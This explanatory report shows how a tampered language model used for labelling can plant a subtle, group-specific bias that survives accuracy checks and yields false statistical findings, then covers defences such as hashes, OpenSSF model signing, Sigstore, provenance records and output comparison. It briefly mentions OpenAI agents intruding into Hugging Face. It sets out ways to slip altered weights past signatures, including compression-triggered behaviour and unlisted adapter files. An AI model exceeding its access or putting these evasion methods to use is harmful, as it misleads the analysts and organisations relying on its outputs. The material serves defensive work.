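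### How far each kind of bias moves overall accuracy

If a share q of the items meets some condition, and a conditional bias lowers accuracy on those items by d, then:

fall in overall accuracy = q × d

Suppose a model labels 10,000 complaints with 90% accuracy, and 2% of the complaints name a certain supplier. A conditional bias that lowers accuracy on those 200 complaints by 30 percentage points adds 60 wrong labels. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%, a change that most people would attribute to chance. A constant bias that lowered accuracy by 30 points on all complaints would reduce overall accuracy to 60%, and someone would surely notice. A constant bias that lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points would also add 60 errors, but they would be spread across all 10,000 complaints.

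The same calculation applies to rates other than accuracy. If one coding request in a hundred mentioned Tibet, the increase CrowdStrike measured would raise DeepSeek-R1's overall rate of vulnerable code from 19% to about 19.1%. If no items in a test meet the condition, q is zero, which is why the screening model in *BadJudge* kept its accuracy on ordinary items.

A constant bias can also go unnoticed in an accuracy score, because it can replace one kind of error with another. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 complaints are serious, and the model misses 500 of them and wrongly flags 500 trivial ones. Its accuracy is 90%, and it counts 5,000 serious complaints, which is the correct number. Now suppose a bias towards "serious" makes it miss only 200 but wrongly flag 800. Accuracy is still 90%, but the count rises to 5,600. A tester who counted the two kinds of error separately would see the change.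 To find the conditional bias, the tester would also have to separate the complaints by supplier, and would need a reason to do so.

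## How biased outputs turn into wrong conclusions

Many findings rest on a comparison of two rates, such as the shares of two suppliers' fault reports that are serious. Two properties of the model determine how its mistakes affect a rate. Sensitivity is the probability that the model flags an item that belongs to the category. Specificity is the probability that it leaves an item unflagged when the item does not belong. The flagged items are a mixture of real cases and false alarms, so:

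observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula for studies of disease. It also covers the limiting case where sensitivity equals 1 − specificity. The model is then equally likely to flag real cases and other items, so the observed rate gives no information about the true rate.

### A false difference between two suppliers

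Suppose a manufacturer uses a model to screen 10,000 fault reports about supplier A and 10,000 about supplier B. In each set, 30% of the reports describe a serious fault. The model normally has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5% of each supplier's reports as serious. That is half a percentage point too high, but the error is the same for both suppliers, so the comparison between them is still correct.

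Now suppose that someone has tampered with the model, and its sensitivity falls to 80% when a report concerns supplier A. Nothing else changes.

| | A, normal model | A, tampered model | B, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reports flagged (of 3,000) | 2,700 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| Other reports flagged (of 7,000) | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Observed rate | 30.5% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 90.5% | 93.5% |

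To see whether chance could explain the 3-point gap, an analyst would usually calculate a z-score. This divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce:

z = (0.305 − 0.275) / √(2 × 0.29 × 0.71 / 10,000) ≈ 4.7

Here 0.29 is the average of the two observed rates. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the model flagged both suppliers' reports at the same underlying rate, a gap this large would occur about three times in a million.

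The test worked correctly, because the model does flag A's reports less often. The analyst's mistake is to assume that fewer flags mean fewer faults. The manufacturer may give A a larger contract because of a difference in quality that does not exist.

Overall accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 92%. The tampered model misses 600 serious reports about A instead of 300, but the extra misses look like the ones the normal model already made. Someone who reread 100 random reports about A would expect to find nine or ten errors rather than six or seven.

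### More data makes the false finding look more certain

As the model screens more reports, the standard error shrinks but the measured gap stays at about 3 points. This table shows typical results for different numbers of reports, with a true gap of zero in every row.

| Reports per supplier | Typical z-score | Typical 95% confidence interval for the gap, in points | Chance of a significant result |
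|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | −9.6 to 15.6 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 7.0 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 1.7 to 4.3 | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 14.8 | 2.6 to 3.4 | almost 100% |

With 1,000 reports per supplier, the analyst would probably conclude, correctly, that there was no clear difference between the suppliers, but with 100,000 the analyst would be very confident of a difference that doesn't exist.

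Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this effect with ordinary models. He used five versions of a prompt to have three models judge 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. He then calculated standard 95% confidence intervals from one model and one prompt. The intervals contained the reference value reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the answer from that one combination of model and prompt.

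The reference value was the average over all three models and five prompts. If the three models shared a bias, Messing's calculation would not count it as an error, so 78% may be too generous.

### Equal error and differential error

Errors that affect both groups equally usually make a real difference look smaller. If the model has the same sensitivity and specificity for A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives:

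observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the normal model, the last factor is 0.85, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 8.5. The factor is between 0 and 1 for any model that is better than chance but not perfect. Equal error therefore can't create a difference where none exists, except through random variation in a particular sample, and it can't reverse a real one.

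This shrinkage has occurred in vaccine research. *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design* describes studies that used billing records to identify COVID-19 hospital admissions. The records included some patients who were admitted for another reason and happened to test positive. These false cases occurred at similar rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which made the vaccines look less effective than they were.

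There are exceptions. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, which covers clinical trials that classify patients by whether they responded to treatment, adds the condition that the errors must be independent of other errors in the analysis. Using one model for two labels can easily break this condition. If a model labels both the severity of a fault and its cause, and a certain writing style causes errors in both labels, those errors can make severity and cause appear related.

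Differential error is an error rate that differs between the groups being compared. The tampered model has it, since its sensitivity is 80% for A and 90% for B. The observed difference then has a second part:

observed difference = (true rate of A − true rate of B) × 0.85 − (true rate of A) × 0.10

The second part remains when the true rates are equal, which produces the false 3-point gap. It can also outweigh a real difference. Suppose 32% of A's reports are serious and 30% of B's, so A is the worse supplier. The tampered model's output gives rates of 29.0% for A and 30.5% for B. With 10,000 reports each, the z-score is about 2.3, a significant result in the wrong direction. A's true rate would have to reach 34% for the two suppliers to look equal.

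A loss of specificity can distort the observed rate more than an equal loss of sensitivity. If the tampering had instead lowered specificity for A by 10 points, A's observed rate would have risen by 7 points, because 70% of the reports are not serious. The difference is larger for rare categories. If only 2% of reports were serious, losing 10 points of sensitivity would lower the observed rate by 0.2 points, while losing 10 points of specificity would raise it by 9.8. Making a company look bad in a rare category therefore takes a much smaller bias than making it look good.

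### Regression coefficients

Analysts often use regression instead of comparing two rates directly, so that they can adjust for other factors. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, a paper on how economists can use such models, give a simple rule for a linear regression in which the model's labels are the outcome:

estimated coefficient = true coefficient + coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables

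In the supplier example, the true coefficient for being supplier A is zero. The tampered model's rate is 2.5 points too low for A and 0.5 points too high for B, so the estimated coefficient is −3 points, the difference between the two errors. Adjusting for the factory or month of each report would not help, because the error depends on the supplier itself.

Ludwig and colleagues also show that a model whose labels are always close to the correct value can still bias the estimate, though by a limited amount. They conclude that only a model that reproduces the correct measurement everywhere is safe for every analysis.

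*Benchmark Illusion* shows that accuracy is a poor measure of the size of such a bias. It simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
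| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate with the smallest absolute error, by a narrow margin. The other two had nearly the same accuracy as each other, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

Conclusions drawn from real data can also change with the model used. *Benchmark Illusion* reanalysed a study of Russian state television, in which human coders had found that news reports credited Russian officials for good economic news more often than they blamed officials for bad news. When eight language models did the coding instead, some reproduced the finding, but two gave the opposite result. In a trial of a literacy programme, all eight models found a benefit, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores.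 The model whose scores agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

Ludwig and colleagues found that the prompt matters too. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts with each model, and related the labels to later share prices. The size and even the direction of the relationship varied with the combination of model and prompt.

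### Errors tied to the people in the documents

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) is an early study of model errors that vary between groups of people. It used interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews, marking, for instance, whether a parent expressed a religious aspiration or a low ambition for the child's education. The researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2, then tested whether the models' errors were related to interviewees' traits, such as refugee status, sex and education.

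For many of the 19 codes, they were. ChatGPT's labels were 90.9% accurate, but many codes apply to few answers, so a labeller can score well by rarely using them. The errors changed some of the findings. According to the sociologists' coding, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's labels gave a coefficient with the opposite sign, though not a significant one. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents had significantly lower educational ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' coding did not support.

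The models overused most codes, some more than others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the human coding but about three times as common in ChatGPT's, so a reader would have got a quite different picture of what these parents wanted.

Ashwin and colleagues compared the language models with small classifiers they had trained on the sociologists' codes. The classifiers were 96.9% accurate, and their errors were related to the interviewees' traits for only one of the 19 codes. The difficulty of the interviews therefore did not make the language models' bias unavoidable. The researchers suggest that the models had learned preconceptions from their training data, in which communities like the interviewees' are poorly represented.

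### How often ordinary models give wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking*, the 2025 study that reran statistical tests with model-made labels, measured the problem on a much larger scale. It covered 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, including tweets, party manifestos and survey answers. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts for each task. The researchers used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, and compared the results with those from human labels.

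The study calculated the rate of wrong conclusions separately for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and those where they showed none, then averaged the two rates. The average was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. GPT-4o, which did best, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

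The false positives are good evidence of differential error. When the researchers replaced the models' labels with random ones, only 8% of the tests showed a difference that the human labels did not. With the models' own labels, the figure was 26% to 33%, even though those labels were far better than random. Errors unrelated to the groups would be unlikely to produce so many false differences. Some of these differences were probably cases where the human labels had narrowly missed significance, and the study found that errors were most common near that threshold.

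The study also measured how often someone could reach a wrong conclusion by deliberately choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination gave a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the hypotheses with a true effect, and a false effect for 94.4% of those without one. Each search covered 90 or more combinations, which gave many chances of an odd result. With a single model and an ordinary prompt, reversals were much rarer, averaging 4% to 16% depending on the model.

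High accuracy reduced wrong conclusions but did not prevent them. On one task, some model and prompt combinations scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling quality but led to wrong conclusions half the time. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models generally did better, so the strongest current models may well have a lower error rate.

Both this study and the refugee study used untampered models, as released by their developers, so neither shows how easily an attacker could plant a chosen bias. But they show that when a model's errors differ between groups, standard analysis can turn those errors into a convincing false finding, even with real documents and fairly accurate labels. The same can happen with errors planted by an attacker, because the calculation doesn't depend on where the errors came from.

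The 68.3% figure doesn't estimate an attacker's chance of success. The researchers could try every combination on the actual documents and see which conclusion each gave, while someone who alters a model beforehand usually can't see the documents or the analysis. But an attacker who can change the weights isn't limited to 18 existing models.

The ordinary error rate also makes tampering harder to recognise. If perhaps three in ten conclusions are wrong even without tampering, a wrong conclusion is weak evidence that anyone interfered with the model. An organisation can correct its estimates without knowing the cause of the errors, since methods that use a sample of human labels work on both kinds.

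### Rankings, thresholds and summaries

A small bias can visibly change a ranking. Suppose a company ranks ten suppliers whose true rates of serious reports run from 27% to 36% in one-point steps, and supplier A, at 33%, is seventh best. The tampered model gives A a rate of 29.75%, about what the normal model would give a supplier with a true rate of 29.1%. A moves up to fourth place, and three better suppliers each drop a place even though the model treated their reports normally.

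Close rankings can be unreliable even without tampering. Messing re-examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. Based on the published margins of error, he could distinguish the two models in 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs. When he also allowed for differences in the software used to run the models, he could not distinguish any. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly warns that when models are used to simulate people in behavioural experiments, their rankings of possible interventions contain less information than the order implies.

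A threshold can have a larger effect because it converts a rate into a decision. If the manufacturer inspects every supplier with an observed rate above 30%, it inspects B but not A, though their true rates are the same. A bias of this size wouldn't change the decision for a supplier far from the threshold, so the harm depends on where the manufacturer sets the threshold.

Summarizing reports in several steps can widen a small gap between suppliers, because the process can apply thresholds repeatedly. Suppose the model reads the reports in batches of 100 and writes a warning about a supplier whenever it flags at least 30 reports in a batch. A second step then reads only the batch summaries and writes an overview for managers. Over 100 batches per supplier, B would receive about 58 warnings and A about 32. The original gap of 3 points has grown to 26, and the overview would reasonably describe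 B as the supplier with persistent problems.

The second step could work perfectly and still produce this false account, because it never received the missed reports. A manager who checked the overview against the batch summaries would find that they agreed. To discover the error, someone would have to read the original reports, including those the model had not flagged.

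## File hashes, signatures and provenance records

Tampering with a checkpoint changes at least one bit, so a defender can look for that change without knowing what bias to expect. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice for model files, always produces 256 bits, which software displays as 64 digits and letters. The same input gives the same hash on every computer, and a slightly different input gives a completely different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes those first eight characters to ef537f25.

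If two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. Two different files would match by chance about once in 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) comparisons, and nobody has published a practical way to make a match on purpose. If the hashes differ, so do the files, but the hashes don't show how much or why. A planted bias, a corrected typo in a configuration file and an interrupted download all produce the same kind of mismatch.

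Comparing hashes also detects tampering that introduces a small bias as reliably as tampering that introduces a large one, because changing one weight out of eight billion changes the hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole model.

### Where the correct hash comes from

The analyst needs a correct hash to compare with. Many download pages show a hash next to the file, which is enough to catch a damaged download. It offers little protection against an intruder who has broken into the hub, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and can edit the page as well as the file. The intruder can replace the file and post the new file's hash, so the analyst's check succeeds on the altered file.

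An analyst can instead record the hash at the first download and compare every later copy with it, which engineers call pinning. This would catch a file swapped on an internal server, or an account that uploads a harmless model and changes it two days later. But *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a pinned hash can't show whether the file was ever the right one. If someone altered the model before the first download, later copies of the altered version will still match the recorded hash.

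A digital signature can expose a tampered file even if an intruder at the hub has also replaced the file's published hash. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The intruder doesn't have the private key, so they can't sign the replacement file as the publisher.

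### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The foundation released the software in April 2025 and the specification in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers the whole checkpoint.

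The signing software computes a hash for every file, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest with a standard form, so the same files always produce the same manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains why one signed list of file hashes is better than a signature for each file. With separate signatures, users would have to collect and check each one, and the files could get out of sync. Separate hashes are still useful because computers can calculate them in parallel, and a user who needs only one of several weight formats can check just those files.

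To verify a model, the software checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to the expected signer. It then hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails.

Suppose an intruder replaces one of a model's weight files on a hub. The new file's hash won't match the one in the manifest. If the intruder also edits the manifest, it will no longer match the publisher's signature. If the intruder signs the new manifest with a different key, the signature will be valid but belong to the wrong signer. The intruder's remaining option is to delete the signature, which works only if the analyst's software loads unsigned models. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, therefore argues that software should refuse to start a model whenever it can't complete a check, even if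 only the signature is missing.

The analyst has to specify the expected signer in advance, because a look-alike account can sign its own model under its own name. Checking only that a valid signature exists would not expose it.

### Signing keys and Sigstore

A publisher can sign models with a key that it keeps for years. This is simple and works without an internet connection, but anyone who steals the key can sign altered models until the publisher notices the theft and users stop trusting the key.

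Sigstore is a free service that lets publishers sign models without keeping a long-lived key. The publisher, or its training system, proves its identity through an existing login service, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, and the publisher discards the key after signing the model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that people can add to but not edit. The model comes with proof of its log entry, so users can confirm years later that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

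Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the log as a protection against a rogue insider who releases a model under the company's name. The log can't prevent the signing, but the company can watch it for unexpected entries. Google, which helped develop the signing software, slightly overstates the protection when it says the log ensures that every user gets the same model. If a publisher secretly gave one customer an altered version with a valid Sigstore signature, the log would contain an extra entry, but somebody would have to notice it. The entry also wouldn't reveal that the model was biased, because the log doesn't contain the weights.

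The signing system can also have faults. In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found that someone who stole a single login token could keep producing valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely, even though the certificate expired after ten minutes. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day they received the report. An organisation that verifies models has to install such fixes, because an outdated checker might still accept forged signatures.

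A broader concern is that the mathematics behind signatures may be weak. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that the two companies found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, though not in the newer American post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether model signatures are affected. If they are, publishers could re-sign their old manifests with a newer algorithm without changing the models, because the signature is in a separate file.

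### Changes outside the signature's reach

A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so weights that an insider had altered beforehand would still pass verification. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that anyone can compare the two manifests. Google says that signing during training and verifying before every use lets users trust the model, provided that nobody has compromised the training systems. Even then, neither a valid signature nor a matching hash rules out poisoned data or bias introduced by the publisher.

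*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program and later change the templates and other small files. An attacker can then alter the model's behaviour without changing any signed file. OpenSSF Model Signing can cover the whole folder, but the manifest will not list a file added later, such as an adapter that the software would load automatically. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject models with unlisted files, and an analyst's own software should do the same.

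An attacker may also supply an older model that the publisher signed. Kliukovkin points out that a rule accepting anything from a trusted signer would allow this, and would also accept a different model from the same publisher. A pipeline could then end up using a version with known errors on certain kinds of document. The rule should therefore specify the model's name and version. Some software distribution systems also publish short-lived signed statements of which version is current, so users notice if someone keeps giving them an old one.

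A file can change after it passes every check. Kliukovkin's proposed design for KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, verifies the model once, before the model program starts. If that program later restarts on its own, it reads the stored files again without another check, and another program with access to the same storage could have altered them by then. CoSAI recommends verifying the model after download and again immediately before loading it into memory. Detecting changes made in memory after that requires checks on the running model.

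None of these checks is possible for a model that runs on a provider's servers.

### Records of how a model was made

A signature shows who released a model, but not how they made it. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim reports something else about it, such as its score on a test. All three depend on the signer's honesty, and users can stop trusting a signer whose claim turns out to be false.

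OpenSSF Model Signing takes its manifest format from in-toto, a system for recording how people build software. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. At every step, the person or machine responsible signs a record of all input and output hashes. A checker can then confirm that each step started with exactly the files the previous step produced. For a model, the steps might be training, fine-tuning, conversion and compression.

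Nesbitt illustrates the benefit with xz, a file-compression program. A trusted maintainer added a backdoor while packaging the official release by hand, so it did not appear in the public source code. Ordinary users had no reason to compare the release with the source. Checking that the packaging step's inputs matched the published source would have flagged the release, because the package contained extra files. Swapping a model's weights between training and release would cause the same kind of mismatch, as long as the training system had signed its own record.

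SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now at version 1.2, is a related framework that grades how rigorously an organisation controls this process. A SLSA record of a software build names the source code, its exact version and the automated process that built it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a study of 1,523 discussions of SLSA on GitHub, which identified complex implementation and unclear communication as the main obstacles to adoption. SLSA also wasn't designed for models. Its general fields could hold the details of how a model was compressed, but filling them in is optional.

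An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and licence. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate these lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The required basic fields were always complete, but information specific to AI, such as a model's limitations and safety risks, was often missing or sparse.

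Even with every field complete, such a list would not be reliable evidence against tampering, because the tool copies its information from the model's public page, which the uploader wrote. Someone who uploads an altered model can name the original as its base and describe the training data accurately. To help detect tampering, a bill of materials would need hashes and a signature from whoever performed each step. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a system that produces signed lists of this kind during training.

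A signed provenance record can still be false. Someone else can check a small step by repeating it and comparing the hashes, but nobody is likely to retrain a large model just to check it. *Atlas* (2025) proposes trusted hardware, which can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Its two case studies involved fine-tuning small models, so they don't show whether the method would be practical for training a large one.

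### When a volunteer compresses a signed model

Compressed copies show why these records matter. Suppose a publisher signs a model, and a volunteer converts it to GGUF and reduces each weight to about four bits. The volunteer runs the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, in order to preserve those more accurately during compression. The table shows invented, shortened hashes for this chain.

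| Step | Hashes of inputs | Hash of output |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher releases the original model | – | 3fa1 |
| Volunteer converts it to full-precision GGUF | 3fa1 | b82c |
| Volunteer measures the importance of the weights | b82c and sample text 90d4 | 77e0 |
| Volunteer compresses the model | b82c and 77e0 | d25f |

The publisher's signature covers the file whose hash is 3fa1, but the analyst downloads a volunteer's conversion whose hash is d25f. Even an honest conversion would change the hash, so the mismatch doesn't show tampering. The volunteer could sign the converted file to prove who made it, but a volunteer who had planted a bias could also sign it.

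A signed record of the whole chain would be more useful, because it would commit the volunteer to a claim that others could test. Someone independent could repeat each step from the publisher's signed model and check whether the resulting file's hash was d25f. A match would show that the compressed file is what those steps produce from the original. Other users could then rely on that result without repeating the work, especially if several people published matching results in a public log.

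In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face as of August 2026, excluding two that contained no GGUF weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough about the conversion for someone to repeat it without guessing. The main gap was the software environment, which the GGUF format has no field for. Only 19 model pages named the version of the conversion program. The original weights and any importance data were available for up to 148 of the repositories, so missing settings were a more common problem than missing files.

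Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four repositories by the same volunteer. Using only the information on the model pages, they could reproduce one. They added two missing details: how many bits the volunteer had used for each part of the model, and how the conversion program rounded certain calculations. With these, seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. The volunteer had made the eighth with an older version of the program whose results depended on the exact type of processor, and Liu and Tsai never found the right combination.

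They could not reproduce the importance data exactly. Starting from the same model and sample text, they got values that differed from the volunteer's by a median of about 0.005%. Even that small difference changed 141 of the 335 parts of the compressed model. A volunteer therefore has to publish the importance data and include its hash in the record.

The earlier conversion to full-precision GGUF was easier to check. For the one model they tested, Liu and Tsai reproduced the volunteer's file exactly from the original publisher's weights.

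### Why the match has to be exact

A download can closely match a rebuilt file and still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai found that two untampered conversions of the same model on different computers could differ in about 0.2% of the weights because of rounding. To distinguish tampering from rounding, they tested statistics on the size and number of the differences. These worked well for large numbers of random changes but could miss changes to just under 0.2% of the weights. In a model with about a billion compressed weights, that is about two million changes.

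Carefully chosen changes were harder to detect. Liu and Tsai made small changes that altered the model's answers to two of three test questions, and none of their statistics detected the changes. After one change, the model answered that the opposite of hot is hot. Comparing hashes would have caught every change.

Checking only part of the file is also risky. If an attacker has altered m blocks of weights and the checker rebuilds a random share f of all blocks, then:

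P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

Checking 1% of the blocks gives about a 63% chance of catching a change that affects 100 blocks, but only about a 6% chance of catching one that affects six.

One setting in the conversion program fixes the rounding problem. It made the results identical across the computers that Liu and Tsai tested, apart from a minor difference in one compressed format in an older version. It made the model's text predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure, which is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, the setting was still not the default.

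A successful rebuild doesn't prove that the compressed model is unbiased. Liu and Tsai note that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that misbehaves only after compression. An honest volunteer who followed the normal steps would then produce the bad file, and so would anyone who repeated those steps. The volunteer can also choose the sample text, and the rebuild would reproduce the effects of that choice.

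An organisation with enough storage can avoid most of these difficulties by downloading the signed original, verifying it and making its own compressed copy, which it can then sign for later checks. This is probably easier than investigating a stranger's conversion, and the usual GGUF software can compress a model without a specialised AI chip.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs each model just before publication, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue includes a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. A valid signature therefore shows that the file is the one NVIDIA released, but not that it matches Meta's original.

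Google's Kaggle, another hub, has experimented with signing models automatically as people upload them. OpenSSF describes a prototype in which authors use the same upload tools as before. This would make signatures much more common, but they would only help detect tampering that happened after the upload. Nesbitt makes a similar point about software registries that sign everything they receive. If someone uploads a malicious version with a stolen password, the registry signs it just as it would a genuine one.

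Elsewhere, signing seems to be uncommon. When the OpenSSF software came out, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025) that users of Kaggle and Hugging Face had no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three software registries because nobody had current figures. There seems to be no public count for 2026 of how many models are signed.

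Even less is known about how often users verify the signatures. Kliukovkin reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that checking a model as it downloads is still manual. In its usual setup, KServe downloads a model from a hub or storage service and starts it without checking the files against anything. A Red Hat add-on can check signatures before a model starts, but only for models that an administrator has selected. Without an automatic check, most users probably never verify the signatures.

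The check adds little time if the computer hashes the file during the download, so speed is not a good reason to skip it. Kliukovkin timed the hashing of a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while computing it afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. The measurements come from one machine and don't include checking the signature, but that step doesn't take longer for larger models.

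### Signatures as evidence after an incident

Signatures may miss the worst cases, since an attacker who controls the publisher's systems can produce valid ones. In December 2024, attackers compromised the automated release process of Ultralytics, a software project distributed through the Python package registry, and the first malicious versions were released with valid signed records of their origin.

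Those records still helped investigators. The attackers later used a stolen access token to upload more malicious versions, which had no signed records. Nesbitt explains that investigators could therefore tell them apart from the versions that had come through the release process. Nesbitt defends signing more generally by arguing that some part of the system will eventually be compromised, and that good records make the damage manageable. CoSAI adds that an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the model and the one that issues certificates.

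Signatures and hashes can also help investigators trace the source of a biased analysis. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its model has been underrating one supplier's faults. If the pipeline verified the publisher's signature just before every run, and nobody had compromised the checker or the publisher's signing identity, investigators can largely rule out the hub, the download and the internal server. They can then concentrate on the publisher, its training data, the prompt and anything that could have changed the model after loading. If the manufacturer had only pinned a hash, it would know that the file had not changed since the first download, but that download would remain under suspicion. With no hash at all, it might be unable to tell which file produced the results.

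The manufacturer can make this much easier by saving the manifest's hash with every set of results and keeping a copy of each checkpoint it uses. If a checkpoint later turns out to be biased, the manufacturer can search for its hash to find every past supplier rating that depended on it.

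## Checking that the running model matches a trusted copy

File hashes and signatures can't reveal a change made after the model has loaded, and customers of an outside provider have no file to check. In both cases, a defender can still test the model's outputs, usually by sending the same prompts to the running model and a trusted copy and checking whether the responses differ.

Running models have changed without notice in ways that a hash of the weights would not have revealed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with modified instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also cites faults in Anthropic's servers that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

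### Why the same weights can give different answers

Requiring the running model and the trusted copy to give identical answers would raise constant false alarms. Most software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so one model can answer the same prompt in many ways. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable.

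The same model often gives different outputs for the same input, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and their order depends on the chip, the software and the other work the server is doing. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of these differences.

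The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same five models on five different serving programs to isolate the effect of the program, which can change the output even when the model stays the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), compared two models on their own machine with the same models at commercial services. Across 100 prompts at temperature zero, the answers never matched exactly.

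An organisation that runs its own model can remove most of this noise. LMSYS describes a mode of its serving software that gives the same result regardless of batch size. Karvonen and colleagues note that with such software and identical hardware, a checker can rerun a prompt and require an exact match. Customers of an outside provider rarely have that option, so they need statistical tests.

### Comparing text

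A two-sample test checks whether two sets of results could have come from the same source. The tester collects answers from the running model and the trusted copy, and calculates a number for how different the two sets are. The tester then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, recalculating the number each time. If the original split gives a larger difference than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, this threshold gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference.

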